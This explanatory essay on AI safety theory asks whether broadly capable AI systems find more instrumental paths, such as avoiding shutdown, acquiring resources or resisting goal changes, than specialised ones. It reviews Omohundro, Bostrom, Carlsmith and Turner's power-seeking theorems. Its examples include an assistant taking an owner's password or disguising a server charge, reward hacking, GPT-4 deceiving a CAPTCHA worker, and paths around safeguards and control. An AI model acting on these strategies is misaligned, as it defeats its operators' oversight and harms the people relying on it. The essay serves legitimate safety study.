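# Instrumental convergence: do broadly capable AI models discover more instrumental paths than specialised ones?

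## What is an instrumental path, and what makes a system general or specialised?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate aims. For example, a bakery and a tree-planting charity both need money, premises and some assurance that nobody will close them down. The claim matters in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, because it offers a way to predict part of a machine's behaviour without knowing its purpose. Commonly listed intermediate aims include gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A machine could do damage by pursuing either of these, even if its purpose is harmless.

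A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, or the result that a task sets for it. An instrumental path is a sequence of steps that helps reach a final goal without being part of it. For example, someone who wants to see a sister abroad may first buy a plane ticket. A convergent path is an instrumental path that is useful for many different final goals. The classic texts mostly concern whether such paths exist, rather than whether a system with competence in many fields finds more of them than a system with skill in one.

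### The thesis and its history

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied the argument to a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so if it compares futures by the number of wins in them, it has a reason to prevent the unplugging, even if it has no fear of death or built-in wish to survive.

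Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard form. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values, which he calls convergent, raises an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both theses hold, an observer cannot infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence but can still predict some of the instrumental values it is likely to pursue.

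The two lists of intermediate goals line up roughly:

| Omohundro | Bostrom | Example with a chess robot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation | An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stay plugged in. |
| Protection of the utility function (the measure of what the system aims at) | Goal-content integrity | A robot with a new goal that includes checkers would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. |
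| Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | Better judgement of positions wins more games. |
| Efficiency | Technological perfection | A faster search algorithm examines more moves on the same hardware. |
| Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | Money buys chess books, tutors and computing power. |

Bostrom qualified most of these. An agent may change its own goals to make a promise that others can trust, and an agent with a reliable expert adviser may gain little from learning more itself. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined four possible challenges to the theory, including moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) and the messiness of human motivation. Bostrom's paper had already replied to the challenge from moral realism. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends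 reasoning, and an agent might have all of these skills without being motivated by moral facts.

The objection that humans have no single stable goal is harder to set aside, because a trained language model may not have one either. But the final goal can come from outside the system. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. If a system pursues an imposed end over a long period, it needs certain enabling conditions to reach that end, whatever it does or does not care about.

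The chess robot has a narrow goal but broad knowledge, so it is not a specialised system. The story needs it to understand plugs, roboticists, banks and tutors. A real chess engine works towards much the same goal but models only positions and moves. It can sacrifice a pawn for a later checkmate, which is sophisticated instrumental reasoning, but its calculations do not include the plug in the wall. Bostrom's thesis varies intelligence and does not address breadth, although he remarks in passing that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

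### Convergent paths and task exploits

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, comes closer to a formal definition. It considers a large set of final goals. For each goal *k*, *U_k* measures how well an outcome meets the goal, and *π_k* is the plan with the highest expected *U_k*. A strategy *X*, such as gathering resources, is convergent if *π_k* includes it for most of the goals; the entry arbitrarily sets the threshold at 90 per cent. *X* is not part of *U_k*, so an agent can gather resources without valuing them for their own sake, just as airline passengers buy tickets because they want to travel.

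The entry also warns against using the idea loosely. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco will get a traveller there, but so will a $400 one, and a sensible plan would include only the cheaper ticket. A step must therefore be at least as good as every available alternative, not just better than doing nothing. Whether it passes this test also depends on how specifically it is described. "Acquire resources" probably passes for most goals, while "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably does not. Experimenters can rarely compute the best plan for every goal, so the workable criterion is whether a step is useful for many different final goals. This looser criterion will admit some steps that have better alternatives.

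A task exploit, by contrast, is an unintended way to score well on one particular task that is of little use for other goals. Suppose a shop owner tells an assistant program to deal with the customers' e-mails by Friday and judges progress by the number of unread messages. Marking every message as read would be a task exploit, because it brings the count to zero without answering any customers and would not help with a different job, such as ordering flour. Getting hold of the owner's password would be a convergent path, because the program could use it to look up orders and issue refunds, but also to order flour, move money or cancel a scheduled shutdown. A practical test is to swap the final goal for an unrelated one and check whether the step still helps. This test does not show whether a step is harmful, since saving a backup of half-written replies is also useful for many goals and most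 owners would be glad of it.

Task exploits and convergent paths both differ from specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way the designer did not intend, by whatever route. A program that marks messages as read games the specification through a task exploit, while one that takes the password to reset the counter does so through a convergent path. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) notes that if the chess robot's utility function rewards a high number in the internal register that counts wins, the robot can raise the number without playing chess. Limited to one robot and one register, this is a task exploit. A general skill at gaining write access to wherever scores are stored would work in far more settings, so the difference between a task exploit and a convergent path is one of degree.

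### Discovery, execution and choice

To take an instrumental path, a system must find it (discovery), be able to carry it out (execution) and decide to take it (choice). The assistant in the shop might never connect the password with its task. It might make the connection but have no way to get the password. Or it might have the password in front of it but ask the owner for permission instead of using it.

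Bostrom's argument is mainly about whether an agent discovers instrumental paths. He holds that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental values it faces. He also expects it to act on them, but this assumes that it pursues its goal without restraint. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for an agent that doesn't act on them, since training, rules or other goals may counteract the tendency. An agent can also decline a path because it would hinder its goals more than help them.

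A system can therefore find more paths than another without taking more. For example, a broad assistant might notice the owner's password, a forgotten administrator account and an unguarded payment key, report all three and use none. A narrower program might notice only the password and use it every time. The broad assistant discovers more paths but has a lower propensity, which is how often a system chooses a path that it is able to take. A system that takes a path must have found it, been able to execute it and chosen to take it. Inaction is much weaker evidence, because it is equally consistent with ignorance, inability and restraint.

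A system can also discover an instrumental path without anything like insight. According to Arbital, a system will not automatically see that more computing power is useful unless it understands itself as a program that achieves more with more resources. But the same entry says that a system can end up seeking computing power without ever having reasoned about it, if programmers add computing power, the system's results improve, and training then strengthens whatever behaviour accompanied the improvement.

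### Breadth, depth and autonomy

Breadth, or generality, is the range of domains in which a system is competent. Depth is how skilled it is within one domain, and autonomy is how far it can act without human direction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) framework as treating these as three separate axes, which it calls generality, performance and autonomy.

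The framework sorts systems into only two classes of breadth, narrow and general, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records the objection that this is too coarse. The objection comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, who grade generality from 0, no ability in any domain, to 5, the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A system at level 1 has mastered a single task such as one game. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, and level 3 covers several domains that call on different abilities. They grade autonomy on a similar scale, along with efficacy, which is the power to affect an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters. Their ratings of four systems show how freely the properties vary:

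| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These systems are old, and the ratings are the two authors' judgement. The broadest systems are not the most autonomous. The car only drives, but its autonomy rating is higher than either language model's. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools is broad but has little autonomy, since it only answers and leaves any action to the reader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has the same generality rating but higher ratings for autonomy and efficacy, so if it found more instrumental paths than ChatGPT-3.5, breadth on this scale could not be the reason.

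The DeepMind framework covers depth, which is not one of their dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that it rates AlphaGo as "virtuoso" within a narrow domain, a level that requires skill at the 99th percentile. It rates early chat models as "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled human, across a wide range of tasks. Like AlphaGo, a chess engine is deep but narrow.

Depth and breadth are different concepts, but they are hard to measure separately. The framework defines breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so the same system can count as broad with a low target and narrow with a higher one. A figure for breadth therefore means little without a stated target.

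Definitions of autonomy also vary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on standards for general-purpose AI, uses a more demanding definition, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision. A system may have that ability even if its operator insists on approving every step, so a fair comparison between systems has to hold permissions constant as a separate variable.

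### Scaffolds, inference compute and reinforcement learning

Much of what a language model can do depends on the software around it. A scaffold, or harness, gives the model tools, memory and a loop that lets it act in repeated steps. Without one, the same model can only produce text. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a scaffold that tracks the state of a proof, calls external tools and controls the search for the next step.

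Inference compute is the computation used while a model works on a task, as opposed to during training. It increases when the model reasons for longer or makes more attempts. Changing the scaffold can alter it even when the model stays the same. For example, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that asking an agent to stop and report a difficulty may prompt extra reasoning while it writes the report.

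In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human evaluations or preferences from those based on objectively verifiable criteria, such as the correctness of a mathematical proof. Either kind of reward can favour an unintended shortcut as readily as the intended solution, so two equally broad systems may find different paths because their training rewarded different things.

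### The question in precise form

Testing whether breadth leads a system to find more distinct convergent paths requires two systems with the same skill in the task's domain, the same tools and permissions, and the same compute, only one of which is competent in many other domains. A broad system with a web browser, a large reasoning budget and an operator's credentials will very likely find more routes to its goal than a chess engine, but that comparison would reveal almost nothing about breadth because the systems differ in so much else. The count should include every distinct path a system finds, whether or not the system takes it, and exclude task exploits. Two passwords to one account hardly count as two paths, but a password and a backup copy on another machine do.

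## Why would broad competence open more instrumental paths?

Useful plans often need skills from more than one field. Suppose the program that answers a shop's e-mails would work faster with more computing power. It could rent a server, pay from the shop's account and write the bookkeeper a note that makes the charge look routine. It would need to know something about servers, payments and people to do this. A program that knew only about servers could not finish the plan and might never think of it.

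In general form, the argument has four steps:

1. Some instrumental paths need skills from several domains.
2. To complete such a path, a system must have every skill that the path needs. To notice it, the system must usually know at least a little about each domain.
3. A broad system has skills in more domains than a specialised one.
4. A broad system can therefore notice and complete more of these paths, and its lead in paths is larger than its lead in skills.

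Step 3 follows from the definition of breadth, and the second half of step 4 is arithmetic. Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the world, and the argument depends on whether they are true.

### What a new skill changes

A new skill can change an agent's behaviour while its goals stay the same. Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that new capabilities can "make new incentives action-relevant". His example is Bob, who learns to hack into bank accounts and becomes more likely both to consider plans that involve such hacking and to carry them out. Money was presumably just as useful to him before, but other people's bank balances did not affect what he did.

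A new skill can also make a path easy enough to be worth taking. Carlsmith observes that most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since having more options makes it more likely that one of them is good. Turner and colleagues have proved theorems about idealised agents based on a version of this idea.

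Specialised systems already outperform people at predicting protein structures, playing chess and detecting cancer in medical images. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that such systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. They infer this from what the systems know rather than measuring it. They also describe how a hostile system with internet access and superhuman hacking skill could break into cryptocurrency wallets, then use the money to manipulate people. This path requires both hacking and persuasion, so a system with only one of those skills could follow only part of it.

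### The arithmetic of combinations

Suppose there are ten skills and each path needs three different ones. The number of possible paths is then the number of ways to choose three skills from ten, which is (10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 120. A system with four of the skills can complete (4 × 3 × 2) ÷ 6 = 4 of these paths. A system with twice as many skills can complete (8 × 7 × 6) ÷ 6 = 56, which is fourteen times as many.

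The size of the advantage depends on how many skills each path needs:

| Skills needed per path | Possible paths | Paths open with four skills | Paths open with eight skills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 28 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 120 | 4 | 56 | 14 |
| 4 | 210 | 1 | 70 | 70 |

If each path needs only one skill, doubling the number of skills doubles the number of paths. The ratios in the lower rows are so high partly because four skills can form very few combinations. For systems with very many skills, doubling the number of skills multiplies the number of three-skill paths by about eight.

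An extra skill also opens more paths for a system that already has many skills than for one that has few. A fifth skill would give the four-skill system six more three-skill paths, because it can combine with any pair of the existing skills, and a ninth would give the eight-skill system 28 more.

### Whether separate skills combine

The table assumes that a system with three skills can use them together. But a person can speak French and know contract law without being able to negotiate a contract in French. A language model also can't have practised every combination of skills during training. With 1,000 skills, there would be about 41 billion different sets of four.

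Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to think that a model doesn't need practice on each combination of skills. They assume that ordinary text mixes skills at random, even within a short paragraph. Their mathematics then implies that a model that gets better at predicting such text must get better at combinations of skills as well as at single ones, even if it has seen only some of the combinations in training. Bengio and colleagues argue less formally that learning systems benefit greatly from exposure to many domains, because this allows reasoning by analogy between them, and that a generalist may end up with skills nobody trained it for.

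If this is right, a broad system learns to combine its skills with almost no extra training. But Arora and Goyal's theory concerns text, and *Skill-Mix* (2023), a paper on evaluating how language models combine skills, points out that the theory did not need to specify what combining skills means. In a plan, each step has to work in practice and produce what the next step needs. A model that can write a good paragraph about servers, payments and bookkeepers may still fail to obtain a server.

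### Which combinations are useful

Most sets of three skills probably lead nowhere. Chess, French and welding, for example, do not combine into an obvious route to more computing power. If one combination in ten is useful, and the useful ones are scattered at random, the four-skill system would have, on average, 0.4 useful paths and the eight-skill system 5.6. Both counts are much smaller than before, but the ratio is still fourteen.

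However, useful combinations are unlikely to be scattered at random. Suppose that every useful path needs hacking. Only 36 of the 120 combinations include it. A four-skill system that can hack has three of these, and an eight-skill system that can hack has 21, but an eight-skill system that can't hack has none. In this case, breadth adds useful paths only if the system has the crucial skill. Long-range planning may be another such skill, since Bengio and colleagues expect any plan for taking control from humans to be complex and to run over a long period. The many paths that a broad system finds may therefore depend on just one of its skills.

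### What the surroundings offer

A system's skills open more paths only if its environment contains those paths. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game has so few positions that people can play it perfectly too. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses this example to explain its title, which refers to agents whose possible strategies people cannot all foresee. But the entry adds that every game runs on a real computer in the real world. It describes a hypothetical program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face. The board and the goal are the same, but only a system that knows about electronics, networks, payments and people could find this path.

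The number of undiscovered paths depends on how rich the domain is. *Rich domain*, a short Alignment Forum entry, defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and if its known rules don't make it easy to prove that a given outcome is impossible. Its examples increase in richness from noughts and crosses as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

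A large space of strategies does not by itself favour broad competence, because a specialised agent can also find strategies that people can't predict. Arbital's standard example of an unpredictable agent is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play chess at least as well as it did. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its unpredictability came entirely from its skill in that one domain.

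A person who lacks knowledge of one domain will miss the solutions that depend on it, however clever they are at everything else. *Strong uncontainability*, a LessWrong entry, asks how someone from the tenth century would cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. Even with the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to work, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity drives a compressor.

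The same entry gives reasons for doubt. Where people understand a domain well, they can rule some paths out. For example, no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. An agent may also be uncontainable in some domains and containable in others. Surprising behaviour is weak evidence of broad competence. Arbital notes that a system less competent than a human may still surprise people by searching a part of the space they find difficult, and suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

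### How good the skills must be

We have assumed so far that a system either has a skill or lacks it. In practice, a broad system may be mediocre at much of what it does. If a path has three steps that each succeed 70 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole path succeeds 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 97 per cent.

Suppose the broad, eight-skill system has the lower reliability and the deep, four-skill system has the higher one. If each tries every path open to it once, the broad system completes about 19 paths and the deep one about four. But if each path takes ten steps instead of three, using the same three skills, the broad system completes about 1.6 paths and the deep one about 3.6. In this example, the advantage therefore shifts from breadth to reliability as paths get longer.

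A low success rate matters less if failure doesn't reduce the chance of success in later attempts. A system with a 34 per cent chance per attempt has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the first failure makes the shop owner change every password, the system gets only one attempt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes solving technical problems from strategic competence, which includes anticipating how others will respond and revising a plan when the first actions fail. A system might have every technical skill a path needs and still fail because it has little strategic competence.

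Noticing an instrumental path takes less skill than completing it. Someone who has never picked a lock can still see that a locked door is the obstacle and that a locksmith would help. Shallow knowledge of many domains may therefore be enough to notice paths in them. If so, broadly capable systems should have a larger advantage over specialised ones in the number of paths they notice than in the number they complete.

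### Depth within one domain

Carlsmith thinks a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than a general one. But a specialist may not need skills in any other domain, and he adds that specialised systems can still be very dangerous. One that excelled at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one that excelled at social manipulation could swing an election. Specialists also tend to be better at what they do. He borrows the example of an iPhone, whose torch and camera are worse than the best separate torch and camera.

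The arithmetic has a related weakness, which is that the number of skills depends on how finely one divides them. Hacking can count as one skill or as a dozen. Suppose two systems each know sixteen techniques. The first knows two in each of eight domains, while the second knows sixteen in computer security. Each system can form 560 sets of three techniques, so the formula gives breadth no advantage. The systems differ only in which sets they can form. All of the first system's sets draw on at least two domains, and 448 draw on three, while all of the second system's sets stay within computer security.

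Breadth therefore helps only if combinations that cross domains are more often useful than combinations within one. There is some reason to expect this for convergent paths, because computing power costs money and people control access to both, so a system trying to get more of it has to deal with technology, finance and people. But a program can protect itself against shutdown by copying itself to another machine, which requires almost no knowledge outside computing. Bengio and colleagues mention that a narrow system might also find a way to create more capable versions of itself. It would then need only one path within its own domain to reach many outside it.

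### Whether one good path is enough

An agent needs only one path to reach its goal. If a specialist can already avoid shutdown by copying itself to a safe machine, a broad system with many other ways to avoid it may be no more dangerous. Breadth could still open more paths, but that would matter less.

Extra paths matter when something blocks the first one. Suppose safeguards block each path with 90 per cent probability, independently of the others. For a system with four paths, the chance that at least one stays open is 34 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for a system with 56.

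Real safeguards are rarely independent, because one measure often removes a skill or resource that many paths share. The broad system still has an advantage here, since losing one skill leaves it with 35 of its 56 paths, while the four-skill system keeps only one of its four paths. The advantage disappears if every path depends on the same resource. For example, an operator who controls the only network connection may be able to close all 56 paths at once.

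### Knowledge of human norms

A system that has learned from a wide range of human writing has also learned what people expect, permit and forbid. It might therefore find more instrumental paths than a specialised one but take fewer of them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make a closely related argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, although they rely on common sense and plainly worded goals rather than on learned norms as such. In an experiment they describe, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The system flipped the red brick over instead. A language agent, meaning a program that uses a large language model to plan towards a written goal, could be told to put the red bricks on the blue ones. The model would distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it. Designers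 could also add constraints in plain language, such as "Do not harm humans".

Flipping the brick is a task exploit, though. Common sense rules it out because it doesn't do what the instruction asks, whereas many convergent paths help with the task. For example, one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's sample goals is to organise a Valentine's Day party, and any sensible planner will see that money would help.

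Their example of keys and chests is more relevant to instrumental paths. Researchers trained a system to open chests where keys were scarce, then moved it to a setting with many keys and few chests. It kept collecting keys as if they were valuable in themselves. A language agent, they argue, would understand that keys are only a means and would stop when it had enough. Broad knowledge might thus prevent some pointless acquisition, but it would not prevent acquisition that serves the goal.

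The main reply is that a model can know what people want without wanting it. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand their designers' wishes whether or not they share them. According to Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, the training algorithm selects goals that correlate with high reward, and the model does not choose them after working out what its developers meant. The selected goals may therefore differ from the intended ones.

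Knowing norms can even help a system break them. Ngo and colleagues recount that an early version of GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told a person that it had a visual impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep robots out. The excuse is plausible only because people generally think it right to help someone who can't see well.

Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, whether moral understanding gets in the way of goals at all. Müller and Cannon argue that general intelligence includes abilities that do not serve an agent's goals and even hinder them, which would stop a truly general system from pursuing a destructive goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some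 goal. He accepts that an AI could entertain the idea that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but entertaining the idea need not change what the AI does.

Even if training does give a system a real commitment to honesty, that commitment may not rule out every dishonest strategy. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from the human one, a wide enough range of money-making strategies will probably include some that it classes as honest and people would not. A wider search is therefore more likely to find strategies that the norm wrongly allows. If a learned norm rules out 95 per cent of forbidden paths, and all the paths in the earlier example are forbidden, the four-skill system is left with an average of 0.2 paths and the eight-skill system with 2.8.

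Training might also stop a system from considering forbidden plans at all. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and thinks it would be great news for safety. But he calls it a "delicate dance", since the system would have to understand the effects of gaining power and yet consistently skip over them when planning. A comment on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay adds that the world may change so much that the underlying model lacks the concepts to reason about it. Common sense learned from human writing is likely to be least reliable about strategies that nobody has written about.

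Knowledge of norms also opens instrumental paths. A program that understands how people grant permission can ask the shop owner for a larger computing budget, which would help with almost any task.

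## What do the power-seeking theorems say about having more options?

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical versions of part of the instrumental convergence thesis. They show that, under certain assumptions and for most final goals, an agent does better to keep many possible futures open than to give most of them up. The theorems count the options that an environment contains, but a system may know of only a few of these, so the theorems don't by themselves show that a system with more skills has more paths open to it.

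### Markov decision processes

Most of the theorems build on a model that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The model uses a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions made in steps. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and picks an action. The current state and action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a numerical reward, and together the rewards represent the agent's final goal.

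A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate, γ (gamma). If γ is 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its full value. If γ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. They keep the rules of the maze but drop the usual score, so that any list of rewards can serve as the goal. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that the player can never leave. For most goals, the best state is one of the thousands that only a living player can reach, though for a few it is the "game over" state.

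### The definition of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over lists of rewards *R*, of [*V_R*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for state *s*, and *V_R*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward that any policy can earn from *s* under *R*. To calculate a state's power, one picks a goal at random, works out how much reward an optimal agent would earn from that state, subtracts the starting state's reward, which the agent can't influence, and averages the result over many goals. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

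Suppose that each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state gets the same reward forever, so the state's power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If a patient agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, the power of its current state is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, the power is 3/4.

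The main theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. It assumes that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and that neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. If a goal's best outcome lies in the smaller set, swapping the rewards of those states in the same way produces a goal whose best outcome lies in the larger set. Each goal that favours the smaller set therefore has its own counterpart that favours the larger one, so the goals that favour the smaller set can't be in the majority. The theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which makes them perfectly patient.

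Shutdown is a single state that an agent can't leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, most rearrangements of its rewards make at least one of those states better than shutdown, so an optimal agent will usually avoid shutdown.

An action that leads to more power is not always the better one, though. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the move towards less power is optimal two thirds of the time, because it leads more directly to two of the three end states than the other move does.

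### A toy case

The effect of extra options is easiest to see in a case with two branches. An agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay active, which lets it choose among *k* end states. It can never leave an end state. All rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent is so patient that only the end state matters to it.

There are *k* + 1 end states, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/(*k* + 1), and staying active is best with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). If the shutdown branch has *m* end states instead of one, staying active is best with probability *k*/(*k* + *m*).

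| End states if active | End states after shutdown | Probability that staying active is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 30 | 1 | 97% |
| 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 30 | 300 | 9% |

This result requires a patient agent. An agent with a γ of 0 would choose based only on the next state. If each branch began with a state whose reward came from that same distribution, the agent would stay active half the time, no matter how many end states came later.

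The probability that staying active is best also rises slowly once there are a few options. In the earlier arithmetic of combinations, a system with four skills had four paths and a system with eight had 56. If each path led to a different end state, the probability would be 80 per cent for the four-skill system and 98 per cent for the eight-skill one, so having 14 times as many paths would add only 18 percentage points.

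A larger *k* also does not mean more convergent paths. Staying active is one path, whether it leads to three end states or 30. Extra end states make that path useful for a larger share of goals, but the question about breadth is how many distinct paths a system finds.

### Where the new options lie

Going from three end states to 30 raises the probability from 75 to 97 per cent, but only if all the new end states require the agent to stay active. If the shutdown branch also grows from one end state to ten, the probability stays at 75 per cent.

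A broadly competent system may well gain options on both branches. Before it shuts down, the program in the shop could schedule a week of e-mails, write instructions for the owner or hand its work to another program. Each would leave the shop in a different condition, so shutdown has more than one outcome. A program that could do none of this would have more to lose by shutting down.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this sensitivity. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The only activity there is harmless and internal, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the reasoning that predicted shutdown avoidance also implies that entering Dreamland is best for most goals. In the toy case, 300 Dreamland states would cut the probability of staying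 active to 9 per cent.

Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers could easily remove the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it gives up counting states, the method behind the original result.

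The same problem affects the active branch. Suppose the 30 active end states fall into three groups of ten, and the states in each group always have equal rewards. There are then only three different rewards to choose from, and the probability drops from 97 to 75 per cent. Money probably opens up futures that differ in ways that matter for many goals, while an extra sheep does not. But that depends on what goals are like, which counting states can't establish.

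### Limited competence as a smaller set of options

The theorem applies to narrow agents as much as to broad ones. For an agent in the Pac-Man maze, staying alive is useful for most of its possible goals, even if it knows nothing about the world outside. Two systems in the same maze also have the same states available to them, so a theorist has to give them different sets of options to compare a broad system with a specialised one.

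Turner and colleagues do this in an appendix, although they don't have breadth in mind. They note that their definition of power gives odd results for agents with limited knowledge. There is always some policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. They therefore replace the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows.

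Their example has two branches. The left branch leads to two end states, both easy to reach. The right branch leads to three. Two of these each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number, and all the other actions lead to the third. An agent that learns by trial and error soon finds both end states on the left and the easy one on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the other two.

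If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2 at the start. One that knows three end states has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6. Knowing more also changes which direction gives the agent more power. The agent with partial knowledge knows of two end states on the left and one on the right, so by the counting rule of the toy case, going left appears to be best for two thirds of goals. With all five known, there are three on the right and two on the left, and going right is best for 60 per cent of goals.

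This example is the closest that any result in this literature comes to the question of breadth. If a specialised system is one that knows fewer of the available options, broad competence can change which steps are convergent as well as how strongly they are convergent. But the example takes the agent's knowledge as given. It doesn't explain how a system comes to notice an option, or why knowing chemistry, say, would help it notice one in finance. Finding the two hidden end states takes a long search or great luck, and knowing another domain would not help.

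### Agents that don't find the best policy

Learned policies are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

More precisely, let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes. A decision procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from *A* to *B* if there are *n* ways of rearranging its settings, each of which turns every setting that leads to *A* into one that leads to *B*, and all the resulting settings are different. So for every setting that leads to *A*, at least *n* lead to *B*. Leaving ties aside, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the settings lead to *B*.

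They illustrate the counting with a simplified Pac-Man who can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a piece of fruit has the highest value in the other four, so Pac-Man survives in two thirds of cases, just as in the toy case with *k* = 2. A procedure that picks an outcome at random also meets the condition, but one that always walks into the ghost does not.

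Turner and colleagues had proved only that goals favouring the larger set are at least as numerous as the others. They asked whether a million ways of swapping the rewards would create a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli answered that question with this theorem, in which the factor *n* measures how much stronger the tendency is.

The kind of option also matters, because having more options favours survival only when the system is choosing among long-run results. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game, the player starts on a platform with five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. If someone can retarget the procedure that controls the player only towards different next actions, at least four fifths of the settings lead to one of the other four actions, and the player dies. If they can retarget it towards different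 final outcomes, most settings lead the player down the ladder, because most outcomes require the player to be alive.

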